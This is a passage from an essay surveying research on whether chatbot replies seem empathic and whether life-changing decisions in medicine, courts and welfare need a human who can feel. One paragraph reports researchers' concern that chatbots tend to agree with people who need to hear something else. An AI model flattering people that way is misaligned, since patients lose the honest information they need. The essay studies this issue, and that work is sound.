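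The percentages may not carry over to a courtroom, because these participants read short descriptions and answered alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. The incentive to follow the machine is clearer. No participant judged a radiologist who had followed a false alarm, but patients rarely sue over an unnecessary second scan. The legally safest policy for a radiologist is therefore to report almost everything the machine flags, even when she is fairly sure the machine is wrong.

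## Can a machine respond with empathy, and does it matter that it is a machine?

Whoever makes a decision, someone has to tell the person it affects, and a machine can now write that message. Suppose an oncologist concludes from a scan that a patient's chemotherapy has stopped working. The patient has asked about the result through the hospital's website and mentioned that her daughter is getting married in June. The doctor can write the reply herself, edit a chatbot's draft, or let the chatbot answer.

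People use the word "empathy" for at least three things. *Cognitive empathy* is recognising what another person feels or thinks. The doctor has it if she realises that the patient is really asking, "Will I live until June?" *Affective empathy* is feeling some of what the other person feels, such as the patient's dread. *Empathic concern* is caring about the other person's welfare and being moved to act on it, for instance by phoning the patient that evening.

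A written reply is good evidence only of cognitive empathy. If it mentions the wedding and offers to discuss what is possible before June, its writer, human or machine, has identified what worries the patient, and she can confirm that. But the sentence "I was so sorry to see this result" doesn't show that the writer was sorry. A doctor can type it out of habit, and one who is close to tears may send two stiff lines. Concern shows mostly in what the doctor does next. The experiments on written replies therefore measure how empathic a text seems to its reader.

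According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A chatbot could plausibly meet this definition without feeling anything, and that may be enough for some purposes.

### Whose replies seem more empathic?

The best-known comparison dates from the first weeks of ChatGPT. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors volunteer answers, and put them to GPT-3.5. Health professionals then judged each pair of replies without knowing which came from the chatbot. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

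The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. One doctor told a person who had splashed bleach in an eye, "Sounds like you will be fine", and added advice to flush the eye and a number for poison control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident and gave several paragraphs of instructions. Judges preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of comparisons, but in only 62% of those involving the longest quarter of the doctors' replies. The judges were co-authors of the study. The result mainly shows that doctors volunteering on Reddit write curtly, and is little evidence of how an oncologist would write to a patient she has treated for two years.

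Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, gave GPT-4 stronger competition. They first used the best five of ten lay writers, then five volunteers from crisis lines in Toronto. (The volunteers normally help people by phone, and their written replies were no better than the lay writers'.)

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked about three kinds of empathy separately. Participants read advice to a friend facing a break-up and rated how much the author seemed to detect the friend's feelings, share them, and want to help.

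| Study | Human writers | Judges | Did judges know the source? | Machine's lead on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Volunteer doctors | Health professionals | No | 1.50 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, first experiment | Selected lay writers | Online participants | No | 0.58 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, third experiment | Crisis-line volunteers | Online participants | No | 0.83 |
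| The same experiment | Crisis-line volunteers | Online participants | Yes | 0.38 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Study participants | Online participants | They read a label, which could be false | Detecting feelings 0.67, wanting to help 0.35, sharing feelings no clear difference |

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that used questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of them, chatbots were rated more empathic than the professionals. In the studies that could be pooled, ChatGPT's empathy ratings were 0.87 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). At that difference, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would seem more empathic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

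The results behind that average range from a lead of 2.08 for the chatbot to a lead of 0.99 for dermatologists. Only one study used a validated questionnaire, and it found the chatbot's smallest lead, 0.15. The models were old, although *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also received fewer negative ratings for empathy than doctors on Reddit.

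In nearly all the studies, the judges weren't told the source of the replies. But in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, three evaluators each recognised at least 69 of 70 chatbot replies. Removing the label may therefore not hide the source. If judges recognise a chatbot's style and dislike it, a blind test will understate how good its replies seem to people who don't recognise it.

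Length doesn't fully explain the chatbots' lead. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) hired people with a background in psychology to answer 101 posts from Reddit users seeking support. The hired writers' replies averaged 234 words, and the three models' averages ranged from 147 to 234. Readers still found the models' replies more empathic, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

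The models mostly used a single template, in which they restated what the person had said, told them their feelings were understandable, and then gave advice and information. It fitted 83–90% of their replies in this sample and 60–83% in a second one. None of the three models described an experience of its own, but 17% of the hired writers did, as did 68% of the Reddit users in the second sample. A patient might find such a reply comforting at first but mechanical by the thirtieth time, and a study of single messages can't detect that change.

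The study closest to the oncologist's task is *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, on end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty health professionals rated explanations for empathy. An estimated 43% of explanations by physicians alone scored at least 4, compared with 42% of those by AI alone and 85% of those a physician had revised from an AI draft. The AI did not outperform physicians here, but the combination outperformed both, which is synergy. The study used scenarios at a single hospital, so it doesn't show how the families of dying patients would react.

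### What the label does

These results change when readers learn that a machine wrote the reply. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a chatbot or a person, with a true or false label. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI, whoever wrote it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report in their summary of the experiment that the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were true. In their own third experiment, true labels removed more than half of the machine's lead, but not all.

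*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used only AI-written replies to isolate the effect of the label. Across nine studies, 6,282 people described emotional experiences and received a reply labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a person had written them. In the first study, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated that study with 272 people and a newer model, and found a difference of 0.47.

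Rubin and colleagues also had the AI write replies that each emphasised one kind of empathy. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that expressed understanding, but lowered ratings of those that expressed shared feelings or care. This makes sense. "I'm heartbroken for you" has much less value if nobody feels that way, but if a reply tells the patient that she seems to be asking about the wedding, she can check that against her own thoughts, whoever wrote it.

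The label mattered less to Festor and colleagues' participants. It had no significant effect in the first experiment. In the second, which showed the label on every page, advice labelled as AI scored about 0.3 points lower on overall quality and on sharing feelings. The study used a strict threshold for significance, and by the usual 5% standard the label would have had a significant effect on all four ratings in the second experiment. Participants were also reading advice written for somebody else, so they had less reason to care whether the author meant it. I think the label effect is real, but its size depends on the situation.

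Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that people rated medical advice as less empathic when it was labelled "human + AI", by about as much as when it was labelled "AI" (0.26 and 0.27 standard deviations). A hospital that discloses that its doctors edit AI drafts could therefore lose some of the benefit that the intensive care study found.

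A hospital that used chatbots to reply to patients would also have a reason not to disclose it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, which also compared doctors' and chatbots' replies, found that readers gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies they believed a physician had written. But this deception could harm honest doctors too. Rubin and colleagues found that people rated supposedly human replies as less empathic if they suspected that AI had helped, so once patients expect hospitals to use chatbots, a doctor who writes every word herself may get less credit for it.

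### Would people rather wait for a person?

Rubin and colleagues let some participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a delayed reply from a person. Many waited for the person because they expected a human to understand them better and care more. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some people even chose to wait for a person who would read their story but not reply.

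In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) repeatedly let people choose between a reply from a human and one from an AI, and always gave them what they had chosen. In most of the studies, people imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. In the last study, they described their own experiences. People chose human replies more often, but rated the AI's replies as better and said those replies made them feel more heard.

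People rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's higher ratings may come partly from people who already liked AI. This self-selection wouldn't explain the general preference for human replies. A patient might likewise prefer to hear from her oncologist, even if she would rate the chatbot's message higher.

### What the ratings leave out

Most of the human writers in these studies were strangers to the people they answered. In only two of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review did clinicians reply to their own patients with access to their records. The chatbot was rated more empathic by 0.48 standard deviations in one, and the clinicians by 0.99 in the other. Two studies are too few to be conclusive, but they give little support to the idea that a chatbot would usually seem more empathic than a patient's own doctor.

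Comparing a chatbot with a rushed doctor can still be useful. If a patient's real alternative to the chatbot is two lines her doctor types between appointments, the hospital should want to know which message she would prefer. But the result wouldn't show that the chatbot writes better than the doctor could with 20 minutes to spare, and giving doctors more time might help as much as giving them a chatbot.

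None of the judges in Howcroft and colleagues' review were the patients who asked the questions, and no study tested face-to-face empathy. In one study, patients at a hospital reception heard the AI's replies aloud, but the judges read transcripts. An oncologist in the room can stop talking when the patient looks away, or sit with her in silence. Ratings of written text can't show whether a machine with a voice could do anything similar.

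Evidence on long-term use is also thin. According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, many of the 23 studies reviewed in *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) covered only short interactions. Zhao mentions earlier research in which people who used AI companions tended to have lower well-being, but this is only a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek such companions. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial suggesting that a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. The trial is better evidence of benefit than a rating of one message, though it doesn't show whether a human therapist would have helped more.

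Comfort may not be good for the person receiving it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes researchers' concern that chatbots tend to agree with people who need to hear something else. The oncologist's patient may need to be told, however gently, that a second round of the same drug won't help.

Feeling comforted also differs from being judged fairly. Suppose the welfare agency suspends an honest tenant's housing support and has a chatbot write the letter. It acknowledges how stressful the news must be and thanks her for her patience. She may feel better treated than she would after a blunt letter, but she still can't pay her rent. If the warm tone makes her less likely to appeal, it will have made her position worse. An agency that tested its letters only by asking claimants how empathic they seemed would miss this, so it should also check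 whether claimants understood the reason for the decision and how to challenge it. (Whether the person deciding should feel empathy at all is a further question.)

### Effort or prejudice?

One explanation for the label effect is that people value the effort and choice behind human empathy. An oncologist who stays 20 minutes late to write a reply could have gone home, so her reply is some evidence that she cares and will probably answer the next message too. Nobody gives up part of their evening to write a chatbot's reply, and a patient can reasonably value it less for that reason.

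The other explanation is prejudice. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* compares people's attitudes to AI with their reluctance to accept that animals have mental abilities, and argues that both can change. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of 36 patients and supporters presumed that only humans have empathy. If that presumption comes mostly from unfamiliarity, it should weaken as people use chatbots more.

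In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, 52 people rated the empathy of technology at 67.8 after five days of friendly conversation with AI, compared with 51.6 after keeping a journal. Their trust in chatbots didn't change. But the experiment was short, and it didn't test whether they would still have valued the same words more from a person.

The existing evidence slightly favours the first explanation. A general prejudice against machines should lower ratings of understanding as much as ratings of care, but Rubin and colleagues found that mostly care and shared feeling lost value. A low opinion of chatbots' replies also doesn't explain why someone would wait for a person who won't reply at all. Effort in the simplest sense isn't a good explanation either, because Wenger and colleagues' participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's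 replies. Perhaps they judged effort by how thorough the text looked, and what matters to people is that somebody chose to spend time on them.

An experiment could separate the explanations better by giving patients the same reply but varying what they are told about how it was written. Some would read that their doctor had spent 20 minutes writing it, others that she had approved a chatbot's draft with one click, and others that the chatbot had sent it alone. If patients valued the one-click reply about as little as the chatbot's, effort would seem to matter more than whether a human was involved. If they valued it as much as the reply the doctor wrote herself, human involvement would seem to matter more. The low ratings for the "human + AI" label suggest the first result. However, the label didn't specify how much the human had done, and the ratings might also reflect prejudice against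 any use of AI.

Researchers could also repeat the label test with the same people over a year of regular chatbot use, measuring the three kinds of empathy separately. If the label effect comes from unfamiliarity, it should shrink for all three. If it comes from valuing a person's choice to care, it should persist for replies that express care, even among people who have come to like the chatbot.

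If the label effect disappeared, that wouldn't prove it had been a prejudice, because people can get used to things that are worse for them. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy doesn't lose its value just because the child doubts that it is genuine. By the same reasoning, a chatbot doesn't care about a patient just because she believes it does.

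## Do life-changing decisions need a decision-maker who can feel?

A machine that can comfort a patient isn't necessarily fit to decide whether she gets a new liver. Many people believe that a machine should never make such a decision, and the usual argument for their view has three premises:

1. Some decisions go well only if the decision-maker has empathy for the people they affect.
2. Empathy requires feeling.
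3. Machines do not feel.

If these are all true, machines can't make such decisions well and shouldn't make them. (The argument also assumes that the human who would decide instead has the empathy. A judge with 60 cases on her list this morning may have little to spare.)

The argument that life-changing decisions require empathy, and therefore a decision-maker who can feel, works only if "empathy" means the same thing throughout. A judge can hardly choose a good sentence without understanding what prison would do to the defendant, but this understanding is cognitive empathy, which may not require feeling. Affective empathy requires feeling by definition, but it is much less obvious that a judge must share the defendant's dread to sentence him well. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to show that good decisions require shared feeling, or a kind of concern that only a feeling being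 can have.

### Mercy and its critics

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the classic case that computers should not do work that calls for respect, understanding and love, even if they could. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him that people confided in it. The AI researcher John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we couldn't tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He argued that a computer has not lived a human life, so its intelligence will always be alien to human concerns.

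Mercy seems to be this kind of work. In a 2026 lecture, the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez distinguished justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is undeserved by definition. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), legal rules can't fully explain mercy, so it will be far harder to automate. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call it impossible to automate even in principle.

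Suppose a court adopted a rule that halved the sentence of any first offender with a sick parent. Everyone who met the conditions could demand the reduction, so it would be an entitlement, not mercy. This suggests that mercy can't be a rule, but it doesn't rule out a merciful machine, because a language model doesn't work through a list of rules. Mercy also can't just be undeserved leniency, since people could get that from a lottery. It has to be a response to a particular person, but whether that response must include a feeling is still an open question.

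Some of what people call mercy is really a correction of unjust laws. The philosophy paper *Mercy* describes a prisoner named Jones, whose life sentence President Obama reduced in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served. He pardoned dozens of other non-violent drug offenders on the same day. His reason was that their punishments didn't fit their crimes, which is a claim about what they deserved. A computer could search prison records for other disproportionate sentences, including those of prisoners whose petitions a president would never read.

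Mercy also has opponents. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, reports that the legal theorist Jeffrie Murphy condemns it as a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality". Dan Markel objects that a merciful judge gives one offender less punishment than she deserves and treats the others unequally.

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues more broadly against affective empathy in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares it to a spotlight that falls mostly on people who are close to us or like us. He also calls it innumerate, because one identified child moves us more than a statistic about a thousand. Bloom discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people read about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for treatment, and could move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. About three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved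 her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

Sympathy can sway judges too. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) discusses whether AI could replace them. In the underlying research, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how favourable the precedents were to the judgment under appeal. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. Prompting it to behave more like a human judge had little effect. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might behave differently. But the experiment shows why it is hard to say whether the judges or the model decided better. A defender of mercy could say that the judges considered the defendant as a person, while GPT-4o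 only applied precedent. Bloom could say that the judges favoured a defendant for being likeable.

Official ideals support Bloom's view. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists emotional discipline among the qualities people want in a judge, and notes that the whole list sounds much like an algorithm.

Bloom still wants decision-makers to care about people. He recommends compassion, by which he means empathic concern guided by reason, so his objections apply only to affective empathy.

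### A sentence, a ventilator and a liver

The claim that good decisions need empathy fares differently in different decisions.

A judge's feelings can help her notice relevant facts, but they are a poor guide to how many years to take off a sentence. Suppose ten defendants have committed the same offence with similar records, and the usual sentence is four years. The judge feels for three of them, who remind her of her own sons, and gives them two years each. That brings the average to 3.4 years, so she could have shown the same total leniency by giving all ten that sentence, without favouring anyone for resembling her family. But her feelings may also lead her to ask a question that nobody else in court has asked, and she may learn that one defendant is the only carer for his disabled mother. That fact would be just as relevant if she disliked him.

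Withdrawing life support is different because the decision often depends on what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Doctors usually ask her family, who love her and presumably feel for her. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues pooled studies that compared relatives' predictions with patients' own answers about imagined treatments, and found that the relatives were right 68% of the time. Loving a patient evidently doesn't guarantee knowing what she would want, and a model trained on many patients' choices might conceivably predict it better.

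Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that better forecasts can't settle some choices, because living through the outcome may change what a person values. A system might put the chance of surviving with severe paralysis at 40%, but that figure doesn't show what such a life would come to mean to the patient. A doctor who weeps with the family doesn't know this either, but she can stay with them while they work out what they think. That takes patience and concern more than shared emotion.

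Affective empathy does the most harm when someone has to allocate a scarce organ. Suppose a donated liver would give a stranger 12 more years of life and the surgeon's own patient five. If the surgeon follows her feelings, her patient gets the liver, it provides seven fewer years of life, and someone she has never met goes without. Fixed criteria protect the stranger, and a computer can apply them. People still have to decide how much weight to give to urgency, waiting time and years gained. They need to understand what it is like to wait for a liver and to care about every patient on the list, but they can do this without feeling more for one patient than another.

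In all of these cases the decision-maker, or whoever writes the rules, needs to understand the people affected. Concern for them matters too, because someone who understands a patient's fears can use them to bully her. Feeling what those people feel is useful mainly because it prompts the decision-maker to look closer.

### Must empathy be felt?

*In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2022), by Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather, argues that doctors need to feel because their emotional response to a patient guides their attention, helping them notice and ask about worries the patient hasn't voiced. Patients also tell more to a doctor who seems moved by what they say. Montemayor and his co-authors think a machine could at most recognise emotions, and that it would be wrong to present this to patients as empathy. The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *AI Will Never Convey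 the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023) that empathy is valuable because a person chooses to spend limited time and effort on someone else.

*In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), by Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, including Bloom, takes the opposite side. It examines what a machine's expressions of empathy do for people, leaving aside whether the machine truly has empathy. A machine doesn't get tired of the tenth patient of the day, and may be less likely to favour its own group.

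Perry and Inzlicht both write about the value of receiving empathy, which has little bearing on who should decide. A hospital could meet Perry's demand by having a doctor talk to the patient about a decision a machine had made. Only Montemayor and colleagues give a reason to think that feeling improves the decision itself, by affecting what the doctor notices. Their claim is about results and could turn out to be false. If a machine asked better questions than a doctor and patients told it more, the doctor's advantage would disappear, even if the machine felt nothing.

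Concern doesn't always come with a feeling. Late on a Friday, a welfare officer may feel nothing about a tenant and still read the tenant's letter twice, because she thinks the tenant is owed a proper answer. Most people would say the officer cares. It is harder to say whether something that had never felt anything could care in this way.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine could feel. Some think feeling depends only on how a system processes information, so a computer might have it. Others think it requires a living body with its own survival at stake. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to talk from people who have feelings and its makers can train it to claim or deny having them. Butlin, Long and colleagues, in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of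 that time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

An objection to machine judges based on their lack of feeling might therefore stop applying. A machine that did feel would also be open to Bloom's complaint, since it might feel more for some defendants than for others.

### A judge who could be in the dock

Several writers have looked for reasons other than feeling to keep human decision-makers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way, which they call *role-reversibility*. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day be on trial for theft herself. This gives her judgment a sense of "there but for the grace of God go I" and makes the verdict a form of self-government. Because a machine can't go to prison, they conclude that the legal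 system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

This differs from the argument about empathy. A juror who feels nothing for the defendant still meets the standard, while a machine with rich feelings would fail it if nobody could punish it. (In their later article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, which brings part of the older argument back in.)

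Human judges often meet the standard only in theory. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, and a judge with a good pension is unlikely to need housing support. Jurors chosen at random come closer to meeting it, which may be why Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat the criminal jury as their central example.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, judges who could face their own rulings have a reason not to invent harsh rules for other people. A machine with no interests of its own to protect may not need that restraint. The reply is weaker if the purpose of role-reversibility is self-government, because people judged by a machine aren't judged by their equals, however mild the rulings are.

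Insisting on role-reversibility can also lead to more wrongful decisions. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility would remain a reason to keep human judges even if machines became better in every measurable way. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison ten of every 1,000 defendants and a machine would wrongly imprison four. Keeping the human judges would then mean imprisoning six more innocent people. One can value being judged by an equal and still doubt that it is worth this harm, especially to the six people imprisoned.

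### What courts may stop valuing

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, worry more about how machines will change what people expect from courts than about individual rulings. They distinguish *equitable justice*, in which a judge uses discretion and moral judgment to fit the ruling to the case, from *codified justice*, in which a court applies standard procedures to the facts. They argue that because AI is cheap, fast and apparently impartial, it makes codified justice more attractive, and that a public used to codified justice will want more AI.

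A housing court might start to publish how quickly and consistently its judges rule. The machine would do well on both measures. A judge who takes an extra hour and spares a tenant whose arrears the welfare agency caused would do badly on both, and no published figure would show what she got right. Over time, the court might treat her as a problem.

Re and Solow-Niederman, as Crootof summarises them, worry that people won't understand AI rulings, that courts will give too much weight to what fits into data, that the public will lose faith in human judges, and that people will stop taking part in the legal system. Solove and Matsumi (2024) share the concern about data. They argue that an automated system that favours what can be counted changes the nature of the decision, and that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle.

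A review in the online journal Jotwell notes that codified justice isn't new. It also isn't always worse than discretion, which has often meant leniency for defendants who resemble the judge. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, would welcome a shift to codified justice. He imagines a country founded in 2030 in which elected humans write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model can also give advisory opinions, so a tenant could ask whether it's legal to withhold rent over a broken boiler before she does it. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written, have to approve of Judge.AI.

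His proposal would move moral judgment from judges to legislators, who would have to foresee every exception. As the speed-limit experiment showed, even a simple law can have harsh results when software applies it literally. Legislators could amend a law after each unfair result, but that wouldn't help the person who suffered it.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to machine judges on other grounds. Even if a system perfectly predicted how a good judge would rule, it would base its predictions on correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax, and not on the reasons that make a ruling valid. A defendant could then receive the correct sentence without it being based on any reason.

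### Answering for the risk

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they think doctors will still be needed to take responsibility for the risk of acting under uncertainty and to answer for the results. They write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", and that someone must answer for the deviation, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

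The oncologist's patient whose daughter is getting married in June might be offered a different drug that would give her three more weeks of life on average but make her too ill to attend the wedding. The guideline may recommend the drug, and she may sensibly refuse it. A machine could ask about her plans and reach the same conclusion, but in Parsons and Rodman's view it can't have anything to lose. They argue that a doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently, and that one who expects to see the patient again thinks about how to preserve the relationship if things go badly.

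A stake in the outcome can also distort a decision. Fear of a lawsuit may push a radiologist to report whatever the machine flags, and a doctor with a lot to lose might similarly press a patient to follow the guideline because that is legally safer. The doctor's stake helps the patient only if the doctor loses more by serving the patient badly than by departing from the guideline.

Parsons and Rodman add that a doctor owns the risk of a decision only if she still reasons about it, a condition many hospitals may find hard to meet. If she approves a machine's treatment plan without thinking about it, she can be sued for it but hasn't owned the risk in their sense.

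### Compassionate judgments without compassionate judges

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, thinks it is a mistake to focus on the decision-maker. He would test an AI judge the way one might test a translator. The program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts rates the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, it is good enough. The panel can look for whatever it values, including compassion. Volokh argues that a machine that passes this test can supply compassionate judgments, if we want those rather than compassionate judges.

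He also reminds critics that human decision-makers can fall short, citing evidence that judges' feelings about the people in front of them often influence rulings in ways the law doesn't permit. He answers the complaint that a machine's stated reasons aren't its real ones by arguing that people often can't tell why they reached a judgment either.

Volokh judges opinions on questions of law, but not fact-finding, by whether they persuade the panel. But a skilled writer can persuade people of something false. To check for this, the program could write the best possible opinion for each side of a case, with each expert shown only one. If most experts were persuaded whichever side they read, the contest would be measuring rhetoric.

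The contest also doesn't test how well judges find the relevant facts, because the panel and the program receive a written set of facts that somebody has already selected. If feeling helps judges mainly by making them notice things, such as the disabled mother whom nobody had mentioned, the contest will miss that advantage. A better test would let the program and the judges question the parties.

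Even a perfect test wouldn't satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who already grant that the machine might produce better results. They disagree with Volokh about whether a defendant can justly complain about a sentence that is correct in every respect. Volokh's position implies that the defendant can't, but he can if it matters who judges him.

Volokh concedes that if the public won't accept machine judges, that may be reason enough not to have them, even if the public is being irrational. But he expects attitudes to change, as they did with in vitro fertilisation, which 26% of Americans approved of in a 1969 poll and 60% in 1978.

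### Is there a right to a human decision?

Existing law gives some people a right to human involvement, but that doesn't settle whether they have a moral claim to it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds. A human decision might be more accurate across the population. It might let the person affected take part and offer reasons. It might be better reasoned or pay more attention to the individual. Or machine decisions might harm society more widely, for instance by shifting power. Huq finds that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision.

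Accuracy can be a reason to leave a decision to a machine. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer. Huq argues in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that appeals to a human can also add errors, as when wealthy parents complain about low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a machine grades 1,000 students and gets 50 wrong. If appeals correct ten of those errors but also raise 30 grades that were right, 70 grades are now wrong, and the new errors favour the rich.

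Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese describes the aim as better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

A good system can still get individual cases wrong. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Better calibration would mean fewer such cases, but even with a perfectly calibrated fraud score, ten of every 100 people who score 90 are honest. Those ten need a way to show that they are honest, and a right to a good system doesn't by itself give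 them one.

Huq also says that machines shouldn't decide when there is nothing suitable to predict or when the decision involves moral judgment. By that standard, a machine could estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, but it shouldn't decide how many years in prison he deserves. People would still make most of the decisions that worry Weizenbaum.

### What the people affected want

Ji notes that research on oversight focuses on the professional who uses a system and tends to neglect the person whose life it affects. Studies that do ask the public mostly find that people want a human. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making moral decisions even when the results were good, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel.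 Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research that finds a similar "human-AI fairness gap" in views of judges.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested what people think a human adds. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists about a system Amsterdam had planned for detecting illegal rentals. One host wanted to talk to someone who "can understand what I'm afraid of". Others said an official could correct the machine's errors or consider circumstances it had missed.

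The researchers then had 223 online participants read about a city that used AI to find illegal rentals. In some versions, the AI decided alone whether to send the owner a warning. In others, it flagged a property and a civil servant evaluated the case and decided. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, integrity and benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) on a scale from −3 to 3.

Participants rated the decision-maker higher on ability, integrity and benevolence when a civil servant was involved. But average benevolence rose only from −1.68 to −0.49, so they still saw more ill will than goodwill. Perceived benevolence also had no significant effect of its own on how fair they thought the process was, whereas each extra point of perceived ability went with 0.42 more points of fairness, and each extra point of integrity with 0.63. They apparently thought a human made the process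 fairer because the decision-maker seemed more competent and principled, not because it seemed kinder.

That counts against the view that people want a human decision-maker for the empathy, but not decisively. The three ratings probably overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Participants were also imagining somebody else's warning letter, and a person waiting to hear whether she will get a liver transplant might care much more about goodwill.

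Earlier studies had mostly found that adding a human to an automated process did little to make it seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this was because the human in those studies only supervised the machine, whereas the human in their study evaluated the case and made the decision. If that is right, people respond to what they believe the human does. That belief could easily be wrong, since nobody told the participants how long the civil servant spent on each property. Crootof also cites a study by Martin and Waldman in which automation made decisions seem less legitimate. Either human oversight or simply notifying people removed that effect, so an agency that cared only about appearances could choose whichever was cheaper.

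### What a signature adds

Most of these arguments require more than a human signature on a decision. A welfare officer could sign suspensions all day without ever meeting or speaking to a claimant.

| What the argument values | What the person must do | Does the officer's signature supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Understand what the decision will do to this claimant, and care | No, unless she at least reads what the claimant has written |
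| Role-reversibility | Judge as someone who could be in the claimant's place | Only in form, if the machine has really made the judgment |
| Equitable justice | Depart from the rule when it produces an unfair result | No, if overrides count against her |
| Ownership of risk | Think the decision through and have a stake in it | She has the stake without the thinking |
| Public acceptance | Be seen to decide | Yes, for as long as people believe she does |

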